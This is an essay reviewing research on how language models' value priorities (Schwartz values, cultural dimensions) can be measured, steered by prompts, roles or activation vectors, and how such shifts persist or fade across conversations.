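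A defender of self-criticism could object to this example on the grounds that a model's priorities among values aren't fixed, and a prompt for criticism may bring out priorities that a prompt for advice does not. Models can also write about values they rank low. They can answer as a person who holds almost any of Schwartz's values, and GPT-4o's reasoning often mentions power when its reply does not. The objection is fair, and it means that a critic could find the imbalance if the prompt gave it a reason to count the imbalance as an error. The instruction to avoid stereotypes gives such a reason, because "stereotype" already names a fault, but "Balance your values" does not, because a model that ranks care above status will rate an answer with that ranking as balanced.

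The remedy would be more likely to work if the critic had an explicit standard, such as that this user cares more about status than about time at home. It could then check the advice against that priority, much as it can check a sentence for missing words. An experiment could give the same drafts to a critic with no standard, one with the user's priorities and one from a different model family, then compare how often each flags advice that a person with those priorities would reject.

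### Keeping a tally

Segerer's medical example avoids part of this difficulty, because his system would examine its past decisions as well as its current answer. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a triage system has assessed 500 patients from each of two groups, all equally ill, and has marked 60% of one group and 50% of the other as urgent. A reviewer might accept each decision on its own, since borderline patients could reasonably be marked either way. Comparing the groups shows a difference of ten percentage points, about three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 20 patients in each group, the same difference could easily be due to chance.

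The critic no longer needs better judgement than the author, because it only has to count decisions for each patient group. This requires a record of each decision with the patient's group and condition, which a model that starts every conversation afresh cannot keep without additional software. Comparing equally ill patients also requires a measure of illness that does not come from the system under review, since the system's bias could otherwise be hidden in the measure.

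The tally also needs a standard to be judged against. Equal rates of urgent treatment would be a poor standard if one group were older and sicker. Equal rates among equally ill patients would be better, although a hospital might care more about how often the system wrongly sends people home. Without an agreed standard, the system could overcorrect, as Anthropic's largest model did with the law students.

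The same treatment would suit value priorities. Any one piece of advice against seeking status could be sensible, but GPT-4o's reluctance to encourage power shows up in a count over thousands of situations. A developer could keep a similar count for real career questions, recording what each user said they wanted and which option the model favoured. The standard would be harder to set than in a hospital, because doctors can often find out later who was seriously ill. A person who turned down a promotion on the model's advice may never learn whether it would have suited them better.

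## Adapting value priorities to culture and situation

Dynamic contextualisation, the last of Segerer's remedies, uses the context of a request to set the standard against which a model checks its advice. Suppose a user whose father has just fallen ill asks whether to accept a demanding promotion. Her situation may matter, and so may her culture, if people around her expect a daughter to look after him. A developer could also have the model answer in a role, such as a recruiter or a family counsellor, or instruct it to put achievement above everything else.

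These kinds of context require different amounts of inference from the model. An instruction to prize achievement specifies which value to prioritise, and a role comes close to doing so. Given the name of a country, the model has to recall what people there value, and it may rely on stereotypes. A description of the situation may not mention values, so the model has to work out which ones are relevant. A model could therefore follow value instructions perfectly and still adapt badly to the case of the sick father.

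### Shifts that nobody asked for

Context can also change a model's answers by accident. Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* by giving an early version of ChatGPT the PVQ after unrelated text. In one experiment, ChatGPT first chatted with another model about chess, history, a poem, grammar or a joke. In another, the question was formatted as a chat message, a configuration file, or code in Python, C++ or LaTeX. In a third, the question followed the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article on a music genre, such as reggae or gospel.

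Conversation topics and text formats shifted the scores for all ten values by more than the order of the answer options could explain. The music paragraphs did so for every value except power. Benevolence, universalism and self-direction scored lower when the question came as C++ code than as chat. Kovač and colleagues concluded that a model is more like a superposition of many perspectives than an individual with fixed values, and that each prompt brings out one of those perspectives.

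That version of ChatGPT is long out of date, and a statistically significant shift on a questionnaire may be too small for a user to notice. But the study separates two abilities that a contextual system needs. It should change its priorities when the context is relevant and keep them when the context is not. For deliberate changes, the researchers rescaled the scores $s_d$ to run from 0 to 1 and defined controllability as

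$$C_P = \underset{d \in P}{\mathrm{mean}}(s_d) - \underset{d \notin P}{\mathrm{mean}}(s_d)$$

where $P$ is the set of values that the prompt asks for. A model that already favours benevolence and universalism gets a positive score for that pair without changing at all, so the researchers average over all four of Schwartz's groups, which largely cancels the default preference.

### Advice when values collide

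In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested situations, roles and instructions on much newer models. Their method, CFProbe, starts from 12 pairs of values on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. Four pairs set self-enhancement against self-transcendence. Setting openness against conservation gives the other eight, because the researchers paired hedonism only with conformity and tradition.

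They wrote three scenario templates for each pair, one public, one professional and one personal, making 36 in all. In one, an upstream nation plans a huge water project that would secure its regional dominance and ruin the ecosystems downstream, so power conflicts with universalism. In another, an athlete about to break a world record sees a rival collapse. GPT-4o turned each template into five stories for each version of the test. Each of the ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 1,440 questions across all versions.

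GPT-4o was also the judge. It rated from 1 to 6 how much the writer of a reply resembled someone with a given value as a guiding principle, and it did this only for the two values in conflict. The researchers subtracted each model's average rating to get a score $S_v$ for each value, then calculated its priority relative to all ten:

$$P_v = S_v - \frac{1}{10}\sum_{u=1}^{10} S_u$$

They compared these priorities with the ones from the PVQ. The following values moved in the same direction in at least eight models:

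| Value | Average shift from questionnaire to conflict | Models that moved this way |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | +0.78 | 10 |
| Self-direction | +0.65 | 8 |
| Benevolence | +0.64 | 10 |
| Power | -0.38 | 9 |
| Universalism | -0.53 | 8 |
| Conformity | -0.99 | 9 |

Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a move from abstract ideals to pragmatic priorities, but the wording of the questionnaire suggests another explanation for part of it. Their version of the PVQ asks the model to compare each portrait with the behavioural guidelines it learned in training, such as helpfulness, safety and neutrality. It makes sense for a model to report that its guidelines favour following rules, but much less sense for it to tell a user to obey every rule. The large fall in conformity may simply reflect that difference. The results also depend on which values are set against each other. Benevolence is only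 set against power and achievement, and few advisers would tell the athlete to run past a rival who is having a heart attack.

The preference for care over power persists when the test changes. In the neutral version of the conflicts, all ten models rated benevolence 1.87 to 2.36 points above their average rating and power 1.41 to 1.95 points below it. Universalism fell but still ranked second in GPT-5.2 and first in Qwen3-Max. These results support Segerer's first premise with evidence from recent models and from advice.

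### Roles and instructions

To test whether roles steer a model, the researchers had each model answer the same conflicts as a character on one side or the other. For the water project, the characters were a national strategist who wants to maximise state power and an environmentalist who campaigns for ecological justice. If roles do steer a model, its score for a value should be highest in the role that favours the value, lower with no role, and lowest in the opposing role. This order held strictly in 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value, with four ties and three small reversals among the rest. On average, scores were 2.46 points higher in the favourable role than in the opposing one. The difference was smallest for security (1.58) and largest for power (3.20).

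The order says nothing about how far a model moves, and that varied enormously. These are the scores for power in four of the models:

| Model | Role that favours power | No role | Role that opposes power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 2.42 | -1.41 | -1.91 |
| Qwen3-Max | 2.12 | -1.88 | -1.88 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.63 | -1.77 | -1.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | -0.42 | -1.95 | -1.98 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's advice scored higher on every value in roles designed to favour that value than in roles designed to oppose it, but even in roles favouring power, its advice scored below its own average rating. Across the ten values, its scores in favourable and opposing roles differed by about 1.3 points, compared with 3.6 for Gemini. A developer who wants a model to argue convincingly for an unpopular view would see the smaller difference as a weakness, but one who worries about models arguing for anything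 on request might welcome it.

The 93 successes are also less impressive than they sound. The strategist's description already mentions state power, so the model only has to write advice that fits the description. And because each conflict is between two values, a role that favours one opposes the other, so the same replies count as evidence for both.

The researchers also told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to act as someone "strictly governed by a single supreme principle", and gave the name and definition of a value. That value ranked first in all 20 cases. It had already ranked first in two of them, but power rose from ninth place in GPT-5.2 and tenth in Qwen3-Max. This is strong evidence that a prompt can overturn a model's default ranking. However, hardly anyone wants career advice based on a single value. The user with the sick father may want achievement to count for somewhat more than it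 does by default, and the experiment did not test whether an instruction can produce a moderate change.

A milder instruction also has an effect. In *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2025) asked an older 13-billion-parameter model, trained without the usual moral guardrails, to continue 1,000 everyday dialogues. They compared a plain request for a short response with a request for one that "aligns with" a named Schwartz value. A classifier checked whether the value was present before and after the reply. The score, from 0 to 1, rises when replies add or keep the value and falls when they lose it or never show it.

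The average score rose from 0.57 to 0.83. Self-direction gained the most, from 0.39 to 0.85, and conformity the least, from 0.44 to 0.54. The figure for self-direction is unreliable, because the classifier labelled that value correctly only 52% of the time in the researchers' tests. A reply also gets the full score whenever the value is present, so a lecture on independence can score as high as a sensible adjustment.

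*Teaching Values to Machines* found that prompting models with one dominant value also changed their answers about donations, helping and everyday behaviour. The links between values and behaviour correlated with those in human studies at 0.59 on average. When the researchers instead showed a model a PVQ completed by a value-prompted model, the average dropped to about 0.42. The paper also cites research in which up to 53% of people had no single dominant value. A full profile would describe such users better than one dominant value, but the models made less use of it.

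### Pressure and criticism

Zhang and colleagues then looked for limits to this flexibility. In the pressure test, they wrote the prompt as an urgent update from a commander, who warned that any delay would cause total systemic failure, ruled out compromise and demanded an immediate choice between the two values. Compared with the neutral conflicts, security rose in all ten models, by 0.58 on average, and hedonism fell in all ten, by 0.47 on average. Achievement and conformity rose in most models, with average increases of 0.39 and 0.33. Tradition fell by 0.54, losing most of what it had gained between the questionnaire and the neutral conflicts, and stimulation fell by 0.32.

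A warning of systemic failure makes safety relevant, so favouring security may be a sensible response to the scenario rather than an effect of pressure itself. The researchers partly answered this objection by giving Qwen3-Max a milder prompt that mentioned limited time but no catastrophe. The shifts in its ten values correlated at 0.74 with those under the standard prompt. But Qwen3-Max is the model whose security score rose most, by 1.29, compared with only 0.07 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

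In the other test, each model read that critics blame a value for hindering social progress or causing harm, then had to assess the criticism and discuss the value's downsides. The judge rated each reply from -2 (strong rejection of the value) to +2 (strong defence). Power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, conformity and tradition got negative ratings in every model. Benevolence (average +0.24) and security (+0.03) were negative in half the models, while universalism (+0.79) and self-direction (+0.57) were not negative in any. When models had to discuss a value's benefits instead, power and conformity still got slightly negative ratings.

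The framing prompts name each value without defining it, and in ordinary English "power" and "conformity" sound worse than "self-direction", which probably explains part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues infer that a model can act on a value it does not endorse. This goes further than the evidence, because the model wrote both the strategist's advice and the essay on power on request, and neither is better evidence of what it really values. The results do show that a role can make a model argue for power without making it speak well of power when asked about it directly.

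A small comparison gives a clue to the source of the resistance. The researchers ran the same tests on Qwen2.5-32B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Under criticism, the rating for power fell from -0.67 to -1.35 after tuning, while the rating for universalism rose from +0.15 to +0.58. In this one model family, the preference for universalism over power existed before tuning, and the gap was much wider afterward.

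All of CFProbe's results depend on GPT-4o's ratings. On a sample of 150 replies, these correlated with three students' ratings at about 0.75, almost exactly as well as the students' ratings correlated with one another. The two-sided design is a greater limitation, because GPT-4o scored only the two values in each conflict and so missed any side effects on the other eight, which Schwartz's circle gives reason to expect. Real requests often involve more than two values, and a single reply cannot show whether a shift lasts through the rest of a conversation.

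### Answering for a country

CFProbe did not vary culture, which is the context that Segerer cares about most. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) did so with cultural prompting, a standing instruction that tells the model which country's culture to reflect. They used a survey by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, whose 24 questions yield six dimensions, such as individualism and the acceptance of unequal power. Eight models took the survey 50 times with no country and 50 times for each of six countries. The distance between a model and a country is

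$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{6} |m_i - h_i|$$

where $m_i$ is the model's score on a dimension and $h_i$ the country's.

Summed over the six countries, the distance fell for seven of the eight models. DeepSeek-V3.1's total went from 1,037 to 792, a drop of 24%. (The paper gives 31%, which comes from dividing by the smaller total.) Llama 3.1 moved away from the requested country in five cases out of six, and its total rose by a reported 27%. The results by country, added up over all eight models, were just as uneven:

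| Country in the prompt | Change in total distance |
|---|---|
| India | -22.3% |
| Japan | -19.1% |
| China | -17.2% |
| United States | -13.2% |
| Iran | +3.5% |
| France | +13.6% |

When asked to answer for France, every model scored closer to the United States than to France, by 72 points on average. As a group, the models were closer to the United States with the French prompt than with a prompt that named no country. The best fit was for the United States, but even there the models missed by about 19 points per dimension, on scales centred at 50.

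Some of the errors look like caricature. When the prompt mentioned Japan, the models' answers were surprisingly strict about company rules and placed so little value on free time that they scored well below real Japanese respondents on indulgence. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 varied their answers most, and Luther and Brown think they moved too far. The exact distances deserve some caution because the method adds a constant to each dimension to centre the results. A model's distance from France, for example, therefore depends partly on which other models and countries were in the study.

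The language of the prompt is another, weaker cultural cue. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025) compared English and Simplified Chinese prompts in six models. With no country named, the total distance to China was 1,350 in English and 1,145 in Chinese. Adding an instruction to reflect China reduced it to 948 in English but only to 1,059 in Chinese. DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1 were closer to the United States than to China under every combination of language and instruction. Segerer used a different DeepSeek model, but this result weakens his assumption that a model from a Chinese company will express Chinese values.

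Cultural prompting may also help least for the cultures that models serve worst by default. In *DiSCo*, Arora, Saraogi and colleagues (2026) asked six models 304 questions about food, family and leisure, each with four reasonable answers from four of 12 cultures. When the prompt gave no location, the models chose British or American answers 35% of the time, about twice an equal share, and Ethiopian and Northern Nigerian answers 3% of the time each. When the prompt gave the user's location and asked for a locally appropriate choice, the models picked the matching answer in 50% to 66% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. Adding the location helped least for Northern Nigeria, Ethiopia and Assam, which were also the hardest cultures to steer the models towards.

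Arora and colleagues also report that prompting widened the gap between well-represented and poorly represented cultures in every model. In DeepSeek V3.2, the gap in average share of selections rose from 0.122 to 0.176. The 0.176 figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study, because it would require the four favoured cultures to take at least 70% of the selections. The prompts named the cultures roughly equally often and the model complied 66% of the time, so even if every failure had gone to a favoured culture, their share would be about 67%. It is therefore safer to conclude that prompting benefited cultures unevenly than that it widened the gap.

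### Letting software write the prompt

If a hand-written prompt works poorly for some countries, a developer can use software to search for a better one. Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026) did this for five models with publicly available weights in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*. They used ten questions from large international surveys, on topics such as happiness, trust and national pride. A weighted combination of the answers gives a position on a map with two axes, one from survival to self-expression and the other from traditional to secular. The aim is to bring the model's position as close as possible to that of a country's people.

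The software, called DSPy, treats the instruction as something to optimise. A second language model proposes different wordings, the software tries them on a set of countries, and it keeps the wording with the smallest average distance. The researchers then measured that wording on countries that the software had not used in the search. These are the average distances for the best of their four set-ups overall:

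| Model | No country | "You are a citizen of ..." | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

Optimisation did better than the simple sentence in four of the five models and worse in Llama 3.3. The results depended on the quality of the proposals. When a very small model wrote them, optimisation did worse than the simple sentence in three of the five models. In GPT-OSS 120B, the best set-up moved the answers for Jordan 4.29 units closer to those of real Jordanians, but moved the answers for the United States only 0.14 units closer to those of Americans, because the default answers were already near the American position.

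Some countries remained outliers after optimisation, and some prompts improved the average fit while worsening it for particular countries or regions. The optimiser can only improve what the survey measures, and Eren and colleagues caution that a shorter distance on ten English survey questions does not necessarily mean better behaviour in a long conversation or a policy analysis.

### Whose standard should a moderator apply?

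Segerer's example of dynamic contextualisation is a moderation system with a different hate speech standard for each region. This raises the question of where each standard comes from. If a post mocks a religious leader in a country where most people find such mockery deeply offensive, removing it could respect the culture, because the insult may depend on a history that moderators elsewhere do not know. Removing it could also stereotype the culture. Plenty of believers enjoy jokes about clergy, and a model that learned about the country mainly from foreign writing might delete posts that nobody there would report. The standard could also serve whoever sets it. If the government defines criticism of its allies among the clergy as hatred, a system that follows local law will silence the critics, and the platform can describe this as cultural sensitivity.

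A relativist would apply the local standard because no one can rank cultures' rules from outside all cultures. This position is strongest on questions of meaning. Whether a word is a slur depends on how people use it, so a global list of banned words will miss some insults and punish harmless speech. But a relativist also has to decide who speaks for the culture. The person who wrote the joke belongs to it too, and enforcing "the local standard" means siding with some members against others.

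Universalists hold that some protections apply everywhere, such as a minority's protection from incitement to violence. The minority can then appeal to that protection even when local opinion and local law are both against it. Segerer treats the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an expression of Western liberalism and contrasts it with Confucian duty and harmony. But a ban on incitement does not require anyone to rank autonomy above duty, so a short list of protections is easier to defend than a whole liberal value profile. Some evidence suggests that the list is needed. A 2025 study by Ke Zhou and colleagues, cited by Eren and colleagues, found that models less aligned with Western populations gave more culturally varied answers but were more likely to contradict human-rights principles.

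The procedural answer focuses on how people make the rules. A platform would publish its standard for each region, involve the people it affects, explain removals and allow appeals to someone independent. This does the most to expose a standard that serves those in power, because outsiders can see who asked for a rule and whom it has been used against. But people who risk arrest for criticising officials will not speak freely in a consultation, so some universal protections have to come first. Within those protections, the relativist's point about local meaning is a good reason to let local people decide what counts as an insult.

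Regional standards could also produce the "moral firewalls" between cultures that Segerer warns of. A moderation system that hides an argument in one region and shows it in another would create one deliberately. That may be worth doing for a slur that only one region understands, but much less so for a political argument that people in both regions need to hear.

### Knowing which profile fits

The experiments mostly measure whether a prompt can shift a model's value profile. With roles and value instructions, the researchers choose the target profile themselves and check whether the model reaches it. The cultural studies have an independent target, but only because survey organisations had already questioned large numbers of people in each country. No survey provides a target for individual situations, like that of a woman who wants a promotion and has a sick father.

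A user's country is poor evidence of what she wants, because individuals within it differ a great deal. If the model gives her less encouragement because people in her country care less about status on average, it fails her even though it has adapted to her culture. Better optimisation would make this worse, because it would fit the advice more closely to her country's average.

A useful experiment would put her question to a model many times, changing one thing at a time. Some versions would add facts that should matter, such as her father's illness or a remark that she has wanted this job for years, while others would add irrelevant details, such as an earlier chat about chess or typing the question as code. Another set would mention only her country. A good system would respond clearly to the relevant facts, ignore the irrelevant ones and treat the country as a weak hint. The experiment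 should also test a much simpler alternative, a model that asks her what matters most to her before it answers.

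## Whether a prompted shift lasts through a conversation

Roles and value instructions can overturn a model's default ranking in a single reply, but a user who asks about a promotion may have ten follow-up questions. An instruction that shaped the first answer may have little effect on the last. When researchers claim that a shift persists, they may mean any of four things:

1. It survives later turns while the instruction is still part of the conversation.
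2. It survives later turns after someone has deleted the instruction or contradicted it.
3. It survives into a new session.
4. It survives a change of task, for example from giving career advice to moderating comments.

An instruction remains in the model's input as long as the software keeps sending it with the rest of the conversation. If a new session carries nothing over, the model returns to its default profile. A new-session test of a prompt-based remedy therefore measures the effect of whatever notes the software has saved.

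### One instruction and a hundred questions

The longest conversations come from *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026), a steering framework unrelated to the study of interacting agents with the same name. The researchers told Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-32B to answer as a person who strongly values, or strongly rejects, what Schwartz calls benevolence, the welfare of people close to them. Each model then answered 100 questions in random order, with the value prompt included only in the first. The researchers repeated this 50 times for each direction and averaged the scores over windows of 20 turns.

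To score an answer, they had an LLM judge rank it among five reference texts whose support for benevolence they had already estimated, and repeated this with three sets of texts. If text $i$ supports the value with strength $\theta_i$, the chance that the judge ranks it first is

$$\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}$$

where the sum covers all six texts. The same rule then applies to the texts that remain. The answer's score is the strength that makes the observed rankings most likely, rescaled to run from -10 to 10. Ranking is steadier than asking a judge for a number. When several models rated the same texts directly, they disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed a value in 48% of cases, compared with 29% when they ranked them.

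The effect of the prompt gradually faded in both directions, and the scores drifted towards neutral. Rejection of benevolence faded slightly faster than support for it. Kim and colleagues show the decline in a graph but do not estimate its rate.

This test covers later turns without reminders of the prompt or opposition to it. If the software resent the whole conversation each time, as is usual, the prompt was still in the model's input at the end, but with 99 questions and answers after it. The change of subject is unlikely to explain why the shift faded, because the random order spread relevant and irrelevant questions evenly. In a separate test with single replies, steering worked about as well on questions with little connection to the value as on closely related ones. That is modest evidence that a prompted shift carries over to a new task while the prompt is recent.

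The experiment compared only strong support with strong rejection, so it can't show whether the models were returning to neutral or to their own default. Rejection faded faster, which would fit a return to the default. For example, a model might normally score 3 on benevolence, and the prompts might move it to 7 or -5. If it closed a tenth of the distance to its default each turn, its score would first move 0.4 points from 7 or 0.8 points from -5. An unsteered run of the same length would have shown which explanation was right.

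### When the user pushes too

Users' values in a conversation may differ from the operator's. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 4 31B play a user who pressed for one value, and steered an assistant towards either that value or its opposite. The assistants were Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. Five scenarios set self-direction against security, and five set universalism against power. Conversations lasted ten turns, and the researchers ran each combination five times.

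They steered the assistants in four ways. The simplest was a system prompt, a standing instruction to favour the value. In the adaptive version, another model checked each reply and inserted a correction when it strayed, with firmer wording for larger lapses. The other two methods worked on the hidden states. Contrastive activation addition adds a steering vector $a$ to the hidden state $h$ as the model writes:

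$$h' = h + \alpha a$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a soft version replaces it with $\alpha' = \alpha\,\sigma(-h^{\top}a)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that Segerer's regression uses to turn a score into a probability. The product $h^{\top}a$ is positive when the hidden state already points in the desired direction, so the method applies less strength in that case. It applies 12% of full strength when the product is 2 and 88% when it is -2.

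The researchers measured values in the hidden states instead of the text. They trained a linear probe, a simple formula that converts a hidden state into a score for each Schwartz value, on texts that earlier projects had labelled. After turn $t$, the balance between two values is

$$A_t = z_t^{a} - z_t^{b}$$

where $z_t^{a}$ is the standardised score for the value that the models favour by default (universalism or self-direction) and $z_t^{b}$ the score for its opposite (power or security). A positive $A_t$ means that the favoured value is ahead.

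When the assistant was not steered, the models tended to follow the user. User pressure made them favour power on average, but not security, where their default preference for the opposing value was stronger. When the user pushed for one value and the assistant was steered towards the other, the value the models preferred by default stayed ahead on average in 39 of 48 cases. It made little difference whether the user or the steering supported that value.

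Liscio and colleagues conclude that the model's bias decides which side wins. But if two equal and opposite pushes cancel out, the model stays at its default, which counts as a win for the default side. The count of wins is therefore weaker evidence about a system prompt that faces no opposing push.

The average balance can also stay above zero when the balance falls steeply. In one set of conversations, the system prompt favoured self-direction and the user pressed for security. Qwen's balance started at 2.10, fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second turn and stayed there. Llama 70B's fell from 1.13 to 0.40 over ten turns, while Llama 8B's stayed between 0.55 and 0.83. Some of Qwen's fall was unrelated to the conflict between the system prompt and the user, since its balance dropped by 0.87 with no steering and by 1.18 with only the user pressing for security, compared with 1.96 when the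 system prompt was added.

The most striking reversal occurred in Llama 8B, when the system prompt instructed it to favour power and the user also pressed for power. The balance moved towards power for three or four turns, then moved back, and by turn 7 universalism was ahead again. With adaptive prompting, the model favoured power throughout.

Adaptive prompting's corrections act as reminders, so comparing it with the plain system prompt shows how much reminders help. The table gives the change in $A_t$ from the first turn to the last when both sides pushed against the default. Positive numbers mean the model moved back towards the value it normally favours.

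| Model | Towards power, system prompt | Towards power, with corrections | Towards security, system prompt | Towards security, with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.41 | 0.13 | -0.09 | -0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.15 | 0.18 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Corrections reduced the return to universalism in all three models, but did little to stop the two Llama models returning to self-direction. Llama 8B moved 0.51 towards universalism in conversations without any steering, so even the figure of 1.15 is not entirely due to fading.

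Changing the hidden states often prevented the reversal but could ruin the text. When the researchers used activation addition to push Llama 8B towards universalism, the model repeated itself until it reached its length limit, and a judge's coherence score fell from about 93 out of 100 to below 25. The soft version did better in some cases. With it, Llama 8B stayed fluent when pushed towards power and ended the conversation slightly closer to power than it began.

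All of these results depend on a probe that is only roughly accurate. Its scores correlated at about 0.65 with the labels on standalone texts, and nobody checked them against human readings of the conversations, so the replies may have changed by more or less than the scores indicate. A change in $A_t$ also doesn't show whether one value rose or the other fell.

### Decay to zero or to a stable level

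Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, challenge the idea that a model gets steadily worse at following instructions as a conversation grows. They compared each model's probabilities for its next word with those of GPT-4.1, which served as a stand-in for a model that keeps to its goal. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y)\,\log\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

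where $q_t(y)$ is the probability that the tested model gives to a possible next piece of text $y$ at turn $t$, and $p_t(y)$ is GPT-4.1's probability for the same text. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The researchers describe its course with the equation

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t$$

Here $g_t(D_t)$ is the systematic change, which depends on how large the divergence already is, $\eta_t$ is random variation within fixed limits, and $\delta_t$ is the reduction due to a reminder, which is zero when there is none. To estimate the systematic part, they fitted a straight line to the changes:

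$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t + \eta_t$$

The intercept $a$ is the expected change when the divergence is zero, and the slope $b$ is how much the expected change varies with the current divergence. The expected change is zero at $D^* = -a/b$, which the researchers call the equilibrium.

The same equation can describe a prompted shift. Let $S_t$ be the distance between a value score and the model's default. If nothing random happens,

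$$S_{t+1} = S_t + a + bS_t$$

As an invented example, suppose a prompt raises a score by 4 points and $b = -0.3$, so the model loses 30% of the shift each turn. If $a = 0$, nothing replaces the loss and the shift shrinks toward zero. If $a = 0.6$, the shift settles at $0.6/0.3 = 2$ points.

| Turns since the prompt | Shift left, $a = 0$ | Shift left, $a = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 2.80 | 3.40 |
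| 2 | 1.96 | 2.98 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 2.34 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 2.06 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

Both shifts shrink at first, so a researcher who stops the experiment after two or three turns could easily mistake one pattern for the other. Reminders can also turn the first pattern into the second. A shift that would fade to nothing by itself will follow the right-hand column exactly if a reminder adds 0.6 points every turn.

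Dongre and colleagues tested the idea on two kinds of conversation. In one, a model had to rewrite a passage as three bullet points in a formal academic tone. These instructions stayed in its context while the user contradicted them by asking for something more conversational or for a personal anecdote. In the other, models played shop or airline customers with fixed goals. The tested models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2-7B.

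The divergence fluctuated around a different level for each model rather than continuing to climb, and in the customer conversations it stayed within a fairly narrow band from early to late turns. Two reminders of the goal lowered the average divergence in those conversations by 6% to 12%. A judge's ratings of how well the replies fitted the customer's profile and goal rose by half to three quarters of a point on a five-point scale. In one rewriting example with a limit of 130 words, Llama 8B wrote 170 and 160 words on successive turns, then 125 after a reminder.

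The evidence for a force that pulls a model back towards its equilibrium is much weaker. If the divergence varied randomly and independently from turn to turn around a constant average, the fitted slope would be -1, because an unusually high value is normally followed by a lower one. The estimate for Llama 70B was -1.05. For Llama 8B with reminders it was -2.44, which taken literally means that each departure from equilibrium leads to one 1.44 times as large in the opposite direction, so the divergence would never settle. Such odd estimates are unsurprising because an eight-turn conversation has only seven changes to fit. With reminders, the estimated equilibrium in the rewriting task fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama 70B.

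The study also does not measure values. Two models could both follow an instruction perfectly and still diverge widely because they prefer different words. Divergence could also remain stable while a value priority slowly fades, as long as the overall wording does not become less like GPT-4.1's.

### Agents that remember their discussions

A model can also appear stable because it never adopted the assigned values. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) built 1,238 personas from respondents to the World Values Survey. They rated each person as high, medium or low on the two axes that Eren and colleagues used, traditional to secular and survival to self-expression. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 4 E4B then played these people in 3,895 discussions of topics such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age, with about six discussions per persona.

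After each conversation, a model summarised what the persona had argued, whether its stance had moved and how its values might change in the long run. The software put these summaries into the prompts for later conversations. An LLM judge then labelled each persona's values on two five-step scales, once for the first two conversations and once for the whole history.

| Model | Expressed the assigned values at the start | Drifted afterwards |
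|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% |

These figures use the stricter of two scoring rules, which counts a "balanced" label as wrong for a persona who should lean one way. Under either rule, far more personas failed at the start than drifted later. At the start, 19.8% of personas were moderate on both axes, but by the end the judge rated only 13.0% that way for GPT-4o, 7.7% for Gemini and 6.6% for Gemma. Many of the others ended up traditional and focused on survival.

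Several features of the design make a finding of stability more likely. The prompt for every turn restated the persona and called values "deeply ingrained", so a model that kept its values steady was partly following the prompt. The judge also rated the first two conversations and the whole history, which included them, in the same reply. Its labels agreed only moderately with those of two human annotators. The low drift rates are therefore poor evidence that values would remain stable without a reminder at every turn.

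The odds of failure were 3.3 to 5.0 times higher for personas whose prompt called for a persuasive style. Atif and colleagues suspect that trying to win an argument competes with the assigned values. In their smaller test of 82 personas without demographic details, GPT-4o expressed the assigned values at the start in 71% of cases. However, this sample covered all value combinations evenly, so it may have included fewer of the difficult moderate profiles.

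This study comes closest to testing new sessions, since summaries from one conversation influenced the next. But every new conversation also restated the original values, and the smaller test removed the demographic details while keeping the summaries. The results therefore can't show whether the summaries preserved the personas' values, changed them or had no effect.

### Priorities that move without a prompt

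A model's values would shift somewhat during a conversation even if nobody had tried to change them. *The Staircase of Ethics* (Wu, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 3,302 dilemmas that grow worse over five steps. In the introductory example, someone who badly needs money finds a wallet. A stranger claims it but doesn't seem to recognise it, then pulls a knife. At each step, the model saw the story so far and its own earlier choices, then chose between two actions that the researchers had linked to different values.

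The six values, taken from moral foundations theory, are care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. A value's score is the share of its appearances in which the model chose it, minus one half, so it runs from -0.5 to 0.5. Care stayed between about 0.13 and 0.24 in every model at every step. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score for fairness rose from 0.026 to 0.182. GPT-4o's score for liberty rose from -0.232 to -0.164, which means it still chose liberty less than half the time.

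Wu and colleagues say that models' preferences changed only in strength, not direction. This holds for most scores, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's score for sanctity went from 0.02 to -0.083. The dilemmas also change from step to step, so a model may simply be responding to new facts. For example, a person who would refuse to give a wallet to someone with a doubtful claim to it might hand it over at knifepoint without valuing honesty any differently.

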